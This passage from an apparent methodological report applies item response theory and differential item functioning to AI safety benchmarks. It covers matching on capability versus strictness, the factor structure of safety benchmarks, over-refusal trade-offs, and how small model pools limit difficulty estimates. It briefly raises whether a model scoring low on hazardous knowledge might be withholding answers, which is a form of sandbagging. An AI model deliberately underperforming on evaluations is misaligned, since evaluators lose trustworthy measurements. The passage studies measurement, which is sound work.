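Chance typically moves these counts by about five, so gaps of 15 or more deserve attention. Under capability matching, the new model refuses 23 fewer hacking requests and 38 fewer harassment requests than equally capable models, with no unusual gap on weapons. Under safety matching, it refuses 15 fewer harassment requests and 15 more weapons requests than equally strict models, with no unusual gap on hacking.

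In logits, the two results fit together:

gap at equal capability = gap in overall strictness + gap specific to the topic

The new model is 1 logit less strict overall than equally capable models. On hacking, the gap is also 1 logit. On weapons, the model is 1 logit stricter than its overall strictness predicts, so there is no gap. On harassment, it is 0.6 logits less strict than predicted, for a total gap of 1.6. Matching on safety removes the overall 1-logit difference as impact, while matching on capability leaves it in.

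Which analysis is more useful depends on the decision. Someone choosing between equally capable models needs to know whether one refuses less often, and matching on safety would hide that difference. A developer deciding where to add safety training would learn more from the topic-specific gaps that remain after matching on safety.

Matching on capability is also difficult because equally capable models may differ widely in how often they refuse, which the averages in the table hide. If their refusals on hacking ranged from 40 to 95, a model with 50 would be low but not exceptional. Wang and colleagues found such differences between developers. After they adjusted safety ranks for scores on MMLU and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), the effect of the developer was 0.34 on one set of safety tests and 0.57 on another. Here, 0 means that developers do not differ and 1 means that the developer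 accounts for all the variation in ranks. When they dropped one developer at a time, the estimates ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 for the first set and from 0.41 to 0.69 for the second, so no single developer produced the result.

### DIF as an unmodelled second ability

The choice of matching ability matters so much because most items depend on more than one. Terry Ackerman argued in 1992 that this is a general cause of DIF, and Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, develop the argument in detail. It has three premises:

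1. The chance of passing an item depends on two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and the analyst matches only on θ₁.
2. The item works in the same way for everyone, so two test-takers with the same θ₁ and the same θ₂ have the same chance of passing, whatever their group.
3. Among test-takers with equal θ₁, one group tends to have more θ₂ than the other.

The groups therefore have different pass rates at equal θ₁, which is the definition of DIF. DIF requires both that the item depends on θ₂ and that the groups have different distributions of θ₂ at some level of θ₁, a combination Ackerman and Ma call a "perfect storm".

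For example, suppose a harmful request is hidden in a long legal case study. Refusing it takes both strictness, θ₁, and the skill to notice the harmful request, θ₂. Let the log odds of refusal be θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ for every model. If reference models have θ₂ = 1 and focal models have θ₂ = −1, then at θ₁ = 0 the reference models refuse 62% of the time and the focal models 38%. An analyst who matched only on strictness would flag the item, even though the same formula describes both groups.

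Ackerman and Ma also give a formula for how far the groups differ in θ₂ at equal θ₁. If both abilities have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and correlate at r in each, it simplifies to

gap in θ₂ at equal θ₁ = (difference in mean θ₂) − r × (difference in mean θ₁)

where each difference is the reference group's mean minus the focal group's.

This means that matching on capability can make equally strict developers look different. Let θ₁ be capability and θ₂ strictness. Suppose two developers' models are equally strict on average, but the reference developer's models are 2 standard deviations more capable, and r is 0.4. The gap in strictness at equal capability is then 0 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.8, so the reference developer's models look 0.8 standard deviations laxer. This happens because the analysis compares the reference developer's weaker models with the focal developer's stronger ones,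 and within each developer the weaker models tend to be laxer.

The gap can also change with θ₁. If the means are equal but the two abilities correlate at 0.8 in the reference group and 0.2 in the focal group, the full formula gives a gap of 0.6θ₁. The gap is positive for test-takers above the average and negative for those below it, so the DIF is non-uniform.

A 1994 simulation by Ackerman and Evans, which Ackerman and Ma describe, shows that whether an item is flagged for DIF can depend entirely on the matching score. The test's 30 items ranged from those that required only the first of two skills, through even mixtures, to those that required only the second. The reference group was stronger in the first skill and the focal group in the second, but the items worked identically for both groups.

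| Matching score | Items flagged every time, or nearly so |
|---|---|
| First skill only | 9 to 30 |
| Second skill only | 1 to 23 |
| Total score | 1 to 9 and 22 to 30 |
| Both skills | None |

Matching on total score left only the items in the middle free of DIF, which drew on the two skills in about the same proportions as the total did. Matching on both skills removed all the DIF. This required the true abilities, which are known in a simulation but not for real test-takers.

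Analysts should not always match on every ability that an item requires. In a school test, θ₂ is usually a nuisance, such as reading skill in a mathematics test, and Ackerman and Ma call it an invalid skill. But when an evaluator matches AI models on general capability, θ₂ is how safely they behave, which may be what the evaluator wants to detect. In the invented example, if the evaluator matched on both capability and strictness, the hacking items would no longer show differential item functioning, and the evaluator would no longer see that the model is lax for its capability.

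This argument does not justify every flag. If a judge marks long replies more harshly, for example, θ₂ partly reflects the length of a model's replies, and a flagged item may be weak evidence about safety. The statistics look the same whether θ₂ reflects safety or length, so someone has to read the items and the replies.

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a fuller form of matching. It estimates each model's position on several dimensions at once, choosing the number of dimensions from the data, and tests for DIF between model families after adjusting for those positions. This is a reasonable precaution when ranking models, since families may differ in their mix of skills. The drawback for a safety screen is that if one of the estimated dimensions is general strictness, the adjustment removes any difference in strictness before the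 test for DIF begins.

Matching on both abilities also fails if groups solve the same item in different ways, which breaks the second premise. Ackerman and Ma simulated two groups with identical distributions of two abilities. On most items, strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other. On four items, this was true only for the reference group. For the focal group, the chance of passing those items was the product of two separate chances, one for each ability. The tests flagged the three most discriminating of these four items in 65% to 85% of 100 runs. In related work by Ackerman, DIF of this kind persisted after matching on both abilities.

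Something similar could happen with the disguised legal request. One developer's models might refuse anything that looks odd, so that strictness makes up for poor comprehension. Another's might refuse only after working out what the user is asking for, which takes both strictness and comprehension. No choice of matching ability would then make the item work the same way for both groups.

### How many abilities safety benchmarks measure

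Safety matching assumes that there is a single safety ability to match on. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published the largest check of this assumption in August 2026. They gave eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 chat models, including small open-weight models and versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. They fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark to estimate each AI model's ability on it. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete scores, to look for a small number of underlying traits, or factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the eight ability estimates.

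One factor explained 47% of the variance in the eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These figures describe how models differ on whole benchmarks, so they don't mean that three factors predict 77% of individual responses.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | – |
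| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

The benchmarks' stated purposes do not fully predict this grouping. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, but it groups with TruthfulQA rather than HarmBench. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it groups with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions that tests for both unnecessary refusals and safe answers. Of the eight benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored only these two by searching replies for fixed strings of text, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. They describe the factor names as summaries of the correlations, not as validated concepts.

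The number of factors is also uncertain. One common test supported three factors and a variant of it supported two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted models with one to four abilities directly to the item responses. Going from one ability to two greatly improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit. Adding a third improved them less than half as much, and adding a fourth much less again. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters heavily, was best with two abilities. All these checks reject a single safety ability, but none of them settles whether there are two or three.

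The clearest reason a single ability fails is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests, correlates at about −0.7 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model can raise its score on most of the suite by refusing more requests of every kind.

The trade-off makes a combined total a poor matching score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A strict model refuses 95 of the harmful requests and answers 45 of the harmless ones, while a lax model refuses 50 and answers 90. Both score 140, so an analysis that matched on this total would treat them as equally safe. It would then flag many of the harmful requests as favouring the strict model and many of the harmless ones as favouring the lax one, but these flags would only reflect the trade-off.

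Reversing the scores on harmless requests fixes the matching problem. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed OR-Bench-Hard, the average pairwise correlation among OR-Bench-Hard, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rose from −0.18 to 0.78. On the combined score, the correlation between the ranking of models from 25 items and the full ranking also rose, from 0.79 to 0.96. The reversed scale is suitable for matching models but not for deciding which one is best, because it measures strictness and a model that refused everything would come top.

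The trade-off is also only a tendency. A correlation of about −0.7 leaves roughly half of the variation unexplained, so some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Two equally strict models may differ in this skill, which can produce DIF on borderline requests.

Spagliardi and colleagues similarly argue that safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm rather than one shared competence. The definition of a safe reply is also shifting. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers have usually measured safety as refusal, but recent work also counts helpfulness, such as explaining why the model can't comply. A matching score made of refusals omits that helpfulness.

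### Separating safety from general reasoning

General capability could not appear as a factor in that study because all eight benchmarks were safety benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) covers both. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a non-profit research institute. It used results from 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of them for general reasoning and ten for safety. BenchMIRT fits a multidimensional version of item response theory, in which each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, a standard form is

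ln(P / (1 − P)) = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d

where a higher d means an easier item.

Ai2 did not specify in advance what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Its analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and produced the same two when Ai2 repeated it from scratch. The table shows how some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension. The direction of such a dimension is arbitrary, and in Ai2's results a higher safety value goes with lower scores on the jailbreak benchmarks. The table reverses the signs in the safety column so that a positive correlation means that safer models score higher.

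| Benchmark | What it tests | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| HarmBench | Refusal of harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Mostly resistance to jailbreaks | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
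| WMDP | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

Most of the jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks measure what their names suggest, but BBQ does not. It asks questions about people in short scenes to check whether the model relies on stereotypes. In one scene, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who is who. A weak model can fail because it loses track of the people, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning more than bias.

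WMDP safety scores correlate with general reasoning slightly more strongly than BBQ scores do, but negatively, because stronger models usually have more hazardous knowledge. A safety total that combined WMDP and HarmBench items would add a measure of missing knowledge to a measure of refusal.

BenchMIRT also found differences within benchmarks. WildJailbreak has 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 250 harmless ones that test for unnecessary refusals. The harmful prompts line up with the safety dimension and the harmless ones with general reasoning. A correlation for the whole benchmark would miss this, because eight out of nine prompts are harmful. (HarmBench's copyright items also differ from the rest of that benchmark.)

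The WildJailbreak result complicates the over-refusal trade-off. Answering harmless requests looks like the opposite of strictness in the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, but more like a skill in Ai2's data. The choice of benchmarks may explain the difference, since a reasoning dimension can't appear in a suite without reasoning items, though the prompts and model pools also differ. A model may refuse a harmless request because it is strict or because it misunderstands the request. To tell these apart, an analysis of harmless items probably needs to match models on both strictness and comprehension.

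BenchMIRT's two abilities help predict individual responses. Ai2 hid some responses, and the fitted model correctly predicted whether each was a pass 79% of the time, compared with 70% when assuming that an AI model does as well on every item as it does on the benchmark overall. All 100 AI models came out by March 2025, so the correlations may differ for current ones. Ai2 also warns that another mix of benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

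### How well capability predicts safety

Matching models on capability is most informative when capability predicts safety results, and the evidence on whether it does has changed. In 2024, *Safetywashing* reported that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities across dozens of models. It also warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

Later work shows that the answer depends on the benchmark and on the models. Ai2 found that scores on three safety benchmarks, WMDP, BBQ and HarmBench, correlate with general reasoning at −0.89, 0.85 and 0.32 respectively. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents resort to harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and LMArena Elo, a capability rating based on users' votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest capability ratings and one of the worst safety results,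 while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly rated and much safer than most models rated above it.

Even on the same benchmarks, a correlation can disappear when the pool of models changes. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on their misalignment tests among their original 21 models, but 0.07 among 19 models they added later and −0.16 among all 40.

Comparing models from the same developer gives little more support for a general rule. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, scores each model on capability and on avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

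### When a gap from general capability is interpretable

These correlations determine how much matching on capability narrows the comparison. If capability and a safety score are linearly related with correlation r, the standard deviation of the safety score among equally capable models is √(1 − r²) times that of the whole pool. For WMDP, with r = −0.89, this factor is 0.46, so matching removes more than half of the spread. A model with far less hazardous knowledge than its capability predicts would stand out, and evaluators could ask whether its developer filtered the training data or whether the model was withholding answers. For HarmBench, with r = 0.32, the factor is 0.95, so matching removes little of the spread, and a low score mostly means that the model refuses less than other models in general, which may still be important but is visible without matching.

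The relationship between capability and safety should also hold within developers, not just across them. If the most capable models in a pool happen to come from a strict developer, capability will seem to predict strictness, and adjusting for capability will remove part of the difference between developers that the analyst wants to measure. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlations within developers varied in sign and averaged −0.14 on the misalignment tests and 0.26 on the jailbreak tests, so an adjustment based on the whole pool could be wrong for many individual developers.

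The groups need to overlap in capability too. If one developer's weakest model is more capable than all of another's, there are no equally capable models to compare, and logistic regression will extrapolate. If the groups overlap only slightly, the matched models are unusual for their developers, which can produce an apparent gap like the −0.8 one even when both developers are equally strict on average.

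Capability estimates should come from items on which safety training has little effect. A model that refuses ordinary chemistry questions will look less capable than it is, and the analyst will compare it with weaker models. Ai2's results give some reason to check for this, because even MATH scores correlate at 0.41 with the safety dimension. That correlation alone does not show that refusals affect MATH scores, since developers with better mathematical training may also do more safety training. Counting refusals on the capability items would help show whether they do.

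Harmful requests, harmless requests and questions on hazardous knowledge need separate analyses because capability relates differently to each. Models' scores on the items must also differ. In one jailbreak test by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not show which of those 11 was safer than its capability predicted. When they instead averaged results over three published jailbreak templates, no model scored perfectly.

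If a gap meets these conditions, the evaluator can say that a model or developer does worse on a certain kind of safety item than others of similar capability. The gap is a difference in test results and does not measure harm in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* likewise points out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. To find out whether the gap reflects general laxness or a few weak topics, the evaluator can repeat the analysis, matching on safety instead of capability.

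## How precisely a pool of models fixes an item's difficulty

Testing an item for DIF means comparing how hard it is for two groups matched on ability, and analysts have to estimate that difficulty from a limited number of models. Educational tests often have thousands of test-takers. AI evaluators have a couple of hundred models at best, which is usually enough to tell a benchmark's easy items from its hard ones. But they have perhaps 10 or 20 models from any one developer, which is far too few to show a moderate difference between two developers on one item.

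### Estimating ability and difficulty together

To estimate how hard an item is, we need to know how able the models that passed it are, which in turn depends on how hard the items are. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the traditional solution, marginal maximum likelihood, alternates between the two estimates.

Suppose the scale has only three abilities, −1, 0 and 1, and the analyst starts by assuming that a quarter of models are at −1, half at 0 and a quarter at 1. A model that passes two items of difficulty 0 then has a 7% chance of being at −1, a 45% chance of being at 0 and a 48% chance of being at 1. The software calculates these probabilities for every model and uses them as weights, so this model counts as 0.07 of a model at −1, 0.45 at 0 and 0.48 at 1. It then finds the difficulty at which each item's expected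 number of passes equals the observed number. The new difficulties change the weights, so the software repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Real programs use a finer grid and usually assume that abilities follow a normal distribution.

Bayesian sampling, also called Markov chain Monte Carlo, draws thousands of sets of abilities and difficulties. Sets that fit the responses and the prior assumptions well turn up more often, so the spread of an item's difficulty across the draws shows how uncertain that difficulty is. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, kept 4,000 draws for each benchmark. Sampling is slow, however. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) calls the most accurate Bayesian algorithms "prohibitively slow", but also says that faster methods, including marginal maximum likelihood,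 capture uncertainty poorly.

Variational inference gives each unknown a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and adjusts the distributions until together they approximate the full Bayesian answer. Lalor and colleagues adopted it in 2019 because marginal maximum likelihood would not scale to their larger data sets. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) reports that its version ran orders of magnitude faster than sampling and was just as accurate.

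Neural estimators use networks to produce abilities and item parameters instead of fitting each value directly. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one network to map a model's identifier to an ability and another to map an item's identifier to four parameters: difficulty, discrimination, and the minimum and maximum chance of passing. A response formula combines the two outputs, and training adjusts both networks to predict passes and fails. Their method predicted 80% of withheld responses correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for older methods.

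The table shows how few models these studies had for the number of items.

| Study | Method | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Marginal maximum likelihood with priors | Up to 192 | 200 to 1,318 per benchmark |
| Truong and colleagues | Marginal maximum likelihood | 172 | 217,268 in total |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | Variational inference | 29 to 82 | 100 to 11,435 per benchmark |
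| Sun and colleagues, benchmarks without agents | Bayesian sampling | 12 | 30 to 4,241 per benchmark |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neural networks | 12 | 41,871 in total |

Predicting responses well does not require accurate parameters for each item. Zhou and colleagues estimated four parameters per item from at most 12 responses. To check stability, they retrained on random subsets of the items, and the resulting difficulties correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with those from the full set. But every subset used the same 12 models, so this check doesn't measure how much the difficulties would change with a different 12.

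Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared all four kinds of estimator on simulated data. They took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated response matrices under three item response models, for 18,000 conditions in total. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable results for both items and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed, so faster software does not solve the problem of small pools.

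### Items that nearly every model passes or fails

Suppose that 81 models all have ability 0. If 40 of them fail an item, its estimated difficulty is close to 0, and one more failure raises it by only 0.05 logits. If two fail, the estimate is −3.7, and if only one fails, it is −4.4, so a single response changes it by 0.7 logits. If no model fails, there is no estimate, because lowering the difficulty always makes 81 passes more probable. There is also no estimate if every model fails, since raising the difficulty always makes that result more probable.

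The discrimination estimate can also increase without limit. If every model above a certain ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that small pools make both problems more likely.

*Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) gives a rule of thumb that an item needs at least eight passes and eight failures for reasonable confidence that its difficulty is within 1 logit of a stable value. A group of 11 models can't meet this rule on any item. On refusal benchmarks, where most models pass most items, even a large pool may not produce eight failures.

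A prior on difficulty keeps the estimate finite even when every model passes an item, but the estimate then mostly reflects the prior and the number of models. With a normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and all model abilities set to 0, such an item gets an estimated difficulty of −3.2 with 81 models, −2.2 with 21 and −1.7 with 11. An analyst who fitted groups of 21 and 11 models separately would find a difficulty gap of almost half a logit, even though no model in either group failed the item.

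### The standard error of a difficulty

For items with a reasonable mix of passes and failures, the Rasch model gives a formula for the error. An AI model with a chance P of passing scores 1 or 0, with variance P(1 − P). The number of passes in the pool therefore has a standard deviation of √ΣP(1 − P), where Σ sums over the AI models.

The next step is to convert this error from passes into logits. If the difficulty rises by a small amount d, each model's chance of passing falls by about d × P(1 − P), and the expected number of passes falls by d × ΣP(1 − P). The software chooses the difficulty at which expected and observed passes agree, so a chance error in the passes becomes an error in the difficulty of

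SE = √ΣP(1 − P) / ΣP(1 − P) = 1 / √ΣP(1 − P)

The sum under the root is the information in the estimate. As *What is Information?* explains, information adds up over independent observations, while standard errors do not. A model with a 50% chance of passing adds 0.25, and a model with a 90% chance adds only 0.09. Strong models therefore add little to the precision of difficulty estimates for easy items.

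An average P(1 − P) of 0.15 is a reasonable working value. It corresponds to a pass rate of about 82% (or 18%) if all models have the same ability. The standard error is then 0.29 logits for 81 models, 0.56 for 21 and 0.78 for 11. Halving the error takes four times as many models. For planning, *Rules of Thumb, Shortcuts, Loose Ends, and Other Off-Topic Topics* (2014) suggests a standard error of 2.5/√N, where N is the number of test-takers. This formula gives almost the same results.

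By Linacre's guidelines, 30 test-takers are enough for most purposes if an error of 1 logit is acceptable, and 100 if the error must stay within half a logit. These may be too few for studying DIF in AI benchmarks, because the guidelines are for measuring difficulty in one group rather than comparing two, and the boundary for large DIF is only 0.64 logits.

### How large a gap two groups need

Suppose an analyst estimates an item's difficulty separately in the two groups that Stewart and colleagues compared on HarmBench, 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the squared errors:

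√(0.56² + 0.78²) = 0.96

An estimated gap must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 1.9 logits here, to be significant at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 398 items raises the multiplier to about 3.84 and the required gap to 3.7 logits.

A true gap of exactly this size would be missed about half the time, because random error puts the estimate below the threshold as often as above it. The table also shows the true gap needed for an 80% chance of detection.

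| | One item tested | 398 items tested |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap needed for significance | 1.9 logits | 3.7 logits |
| Equivalent drop from a 90% pass rate | To 57% | To 18% |
| True gap detected 80% of the time | 2.7 logits | 4.5 logits |
| Equivalent drop from a 90% pass rate | To 38% | To 9% |

After correction for multiple tests, the comparison will reliably flag an item only if one developer's models nearly always refuse it and equally strict models from the other nearly always comply. Detecting a gap of 0.64 logits 80% of the time would take about 255 models per group for a single test, or about 710 per group after correction for 398 tests. Adding models to only one group would not help much. With 11 Anthropic models, the detection threshold for a single test would still be 1.5 logits even if the number of OpenAI models were unlimited.

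The Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression use the same passes and failures, so they have roughly the same limit, even though they don't estimate separate difficulties.

These figures are also optimistic for HarmBench. OpenAI's models pass 87% of its items on average and Anthropic's pass 89%, so the average P(1 − P) is at most 0.12 for OpenAI's models and 0.10 for Anthropic's. For an item with average information, the thresholds rise to at least 2.3 and 4.4 logits. The formula is also doubtful here because 11 models with an 89% pass rate produce only about one failure per item.

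The calculation leaves out several other sources of error:

- **The zero point.** Linacre (2005), in *Standard Errors*, adds the uncertainty of each scale's origin when comparing measures from two scales. If ten anchor items set the common zero and each has an error of 0.96, the zero is uncertain by about 0.3 logits. With hundreds of clean anchors, this error is negligible.
- **Misfit.** The formula assumes that the Rasch model is correct. Winsteps' *Standard errors* recommends multiplying by the square root of a misfit statistic when that statistic is above 1. If the responses have 44% more variance than the model predicts, the standard error rises by 20%.
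- **Near-duplicates.** The pool of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues includes GPT-4o-mini under both its general name and a dated version. If two entries give almost the same responses, the second adds little information, but the formula counts it in full.

Scoring replies on a graded scale instead of pass or fail might not make the errors more predictable. *The effect of sample size on item parameter estimation* found that the actual errors can be substantially larger than the calculated ones for exam questions with several possible marks.

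### Priors and the split-half check

The two-parameter model is more demanding because it estimates a discrimination for each item as well as a difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how stable the discriminations were by splitting their pool of models in half and fitting the two-parameter model to each half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second.

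| Benchmark | Retained without priors | Retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

These figures are averages over ten random splits. Without priors, most of the apparent discrimination of the best items was due to which models happened to be in the first half. Choosing the 25 highest estimates favours items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, and those overestimates do not carry over to other models.

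The priors are a log-normal distribution for discrimination and a normal distribution for the item's intercept, which combines difficulty and discrimination. They reduce the errors, but better retention doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would produce 100% retention and reveal nothing about the items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the parameter distribution unchanged, which makes this less of a concern. Even so, the best items lost about a quarter to a third of their discrimination. The check also doesn't directly test difficulty, which is usually easier to estimate.

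Fits without priors had other problems. On most benchmarks, the software reached its iteration limit before the two-parameter model converged. On several, a four-parameter model fitted worse than the three-parameter model it contains, which is impossible if the software has found the best fit. The statistical models had up to about 5,000 parameters, estimated from the responses of only about 170 AI models.

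Other researchers have chosen the Rasch model for this reason. Truong and colleagues found that two- and three-parameter models predicted withheld responses no better than the Rasch model did, and suggest that 172 models were too few. Sun and colleagues found that the Rasch model (with a guessing parameter on multiple-choice benchmarks) had the better BIC on 21 of 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the sampler had numerical failures when fitting the two-parameter model, including 983 on one set of 385 mathematics problems, compared with none for the Rasch model.

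For safety items, the Rasch model could produce false DIF, but a more realistic curve may have parameters too uncertain to compare between groups. Priors help, provided the analyst checks that the DIF flags don't depend on the strength of the priors.

### Leaving out one model at a time

Sun and colleagues argue that 12 models are enough for stable difficulties if their abilities vary widely. They chose one at random from each of ten tiers of a public leaderboard, plus one from the top and one from the bottom. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. For each of 21 benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics, coding and medicine, they removed each model in turn, re-estimated the difficulties from the other 11 and compared them with the originals.

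The correlations averaged 0.993 across benchmarks. The lowest benchmark average was 0.972, on logic puzzles with five objects, and the lowest single correlation was 0.914, on a version with three objects.

These numbers could look excellent even if the estimates were poor, because the two sets of estimates share 11 models and therefore most of their errors. Suppose each estimated difficulty is the true one plus the average of 12 independent errors of similar size, one from each model. If all items were equally hard, the estimates would differ only because of error. Removing one model would leave 11 of the 12 errors in place, and the old and new estimates would correlate at √(11/12), or about 0.96. Estimates from two pools with no models in common would have a correlation of 0.

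On the same assumptions, a leave-one-out correlation r implies a correlation between two separate pools of 12 models of

1 − 11 × (1/r² − 1)

This gives about 0.84 for the overall average of 0.993, but only about 0.36 for the lowest benchmark average, 0.972. Both figures are approximate because some models influence the estimates more than others, but they show how much a small drop in r can matter. A direct test would estimate the difficulties from two pools with no models in common.

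The test is still useful for checking whether one unusual model dominates the results, but it can't show that another 12 models would produce the same difficulties.

Repeated runs are similarly limited, because a model that misinterprets a question will probably do so in most of its runs. Sun and colleagues gave each item to each model up to 32 times. With eight runs each, 12 models produce 96 results. If all 96 were independent, the standard error would be 0.26 logits, slightly better than with 81 models run once each. More runs give a better estimate of how hard the item is for these 12 models, but they can't replace other models, because runs of the same model aren't independent.

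### Fit checks on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues checked their fits to six safety benchmarks by comparing each item's observed pass rate with the rate the fitted model predicts for the same pool. The typical error ranged from 0.008 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial dialogues, to 0.038 on the biology part of WMDP.

They describe this as a check of whether the fit recovers the data, not as a test on new models. This matters because estimation matches expected passes to observed ones. A Rasch model without priors would reproduce every item's pass rate exactly, whether the pool had 12 models or 12,000. In fact, the smallest error came from a benchmark where 67 of 77 models have safety scores above 0.95, so many items have few failures and their difficulties are poorly determined.

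Their tests on held-out models are more informative. They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the item parameters from the rest and used those parameters to choose items for the ten. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six items per model were enough to rank the ten almost as the full benchmark does, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Item parameters estimated from about 70 models can therefore be good enough to rank other models.

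SafetyBench was the exception. The parameters of its 11,435 items were estimated from only 19 of its 29 models, with the other ten set aside. Random selection needed about 556 items to reach a correlation of 0.90, while selection by estimated information had not reached it with 3,000. This may be because, with so few models, the items that looked most informative were often just those whose information had been overestimated by chance.

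Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that difficulty and discrimination are specific to the models in the pool, not intrinsic to the items. The standard error describes how much the difficulty would vary between similar pools, not how it would change with a different kind of model.

### Uses that tolerate the error

Ranking items by difficulty works well if they are far enough apart. The table shows how often chance would put two items in the wrong order, again assuming an average P(1 − P) of 0.15.

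| Models in the pool | Standard error | Wrong order, items 2 logits apart | Wrong order, items 0.5 logits apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.29 | Below 0.1% | 11% |
| 21 | 0.56 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 11 | 0.78 | 3% | 32% |

Even a pool of 11 models is usually enough to separate easy items from hard ones, so broad difficulty bands are reliable for most items, except those near a boundary between bands. The exact order of items of similar difficulty is much less reliable.

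Measuring a model's ability requires less precise difficulties, because errors in them partly cancel out over many items. Linacre cites 1970s work that found that random errors of up to half a logit have a negligible effect on a test-taker's measure, even on fairly short tests. Statistics about a whole benchmark are similarly stable. Sun and colleagues measured how far each benchmark's difficulties were from an even spread, and uncertainty in the difficulties typically changed the result by only about a tenth. The widest gap between neighbouring items was more uncertain, because it depends on only two difficulties.

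Flagging a single item for DIF doesn't have this protection, because the result depends on one difference between two uncertain difficulty estimates. Testing hundreds of items raises the threshold for flagging further. With groups of 21 and 11 models, an item that isn't flagged may still have DIF several times the usual boundary for a large effect.

With small groups, testing a bundle of items together, as SIBTEST can, works better than testing each item separately. If 20 cybercrime prompts all have the same gap and their errors are independent, the standard error falls from 0.96 logits for one prompt to 0.21 for the average, and a gap of about 0.4 becomes significant. The errors won't be fully independent, though, because the same models answer all 20 prompts. If two of the 11 Anthropic models happened to be unusually strict about cybercrime, they would shift the gap across the whole set,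 and adding more prompts would not correct it.

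## Whether difficulty holds when the models, the judge or the language change

Even a precise difficulty estimate describes only one pool of models, scored by one judge in one language. Suppose an analyst estimates the same items' difficulties from two separate pools of 81 models. With a standard error of about 0.29 logits in each pool, chance alone would make the two estimates for an item differ by about 0.41 logits. If the typical difference is actually 1 logit, the true difficulties must also differ between the pools, typically by

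√(1² − 0.41²) = 0.91 logits

Adding models of the same kinds to both pools would shrink the 0.41 but not the 0.91, so a small standard error is not evidence that an item's difficulty will hold for other models.

### Drift between model generations

In psychometrics, parameter drift is a change in an item's parameters over time. Cook, Eignor and Petersen (1985) examined it on tests such as the SAT in *A Study of the Temporal Stability of IRT Item Parameter Estimates*, using two samples of examinees who had answered the same items at different times. On AI benchmarks, the samples can be two generations of models. If an item is easier for 2026 models than for 2024 models of equal ability, it has DIF between generations, and an analyst can test for this the same way as for DIF between developers.

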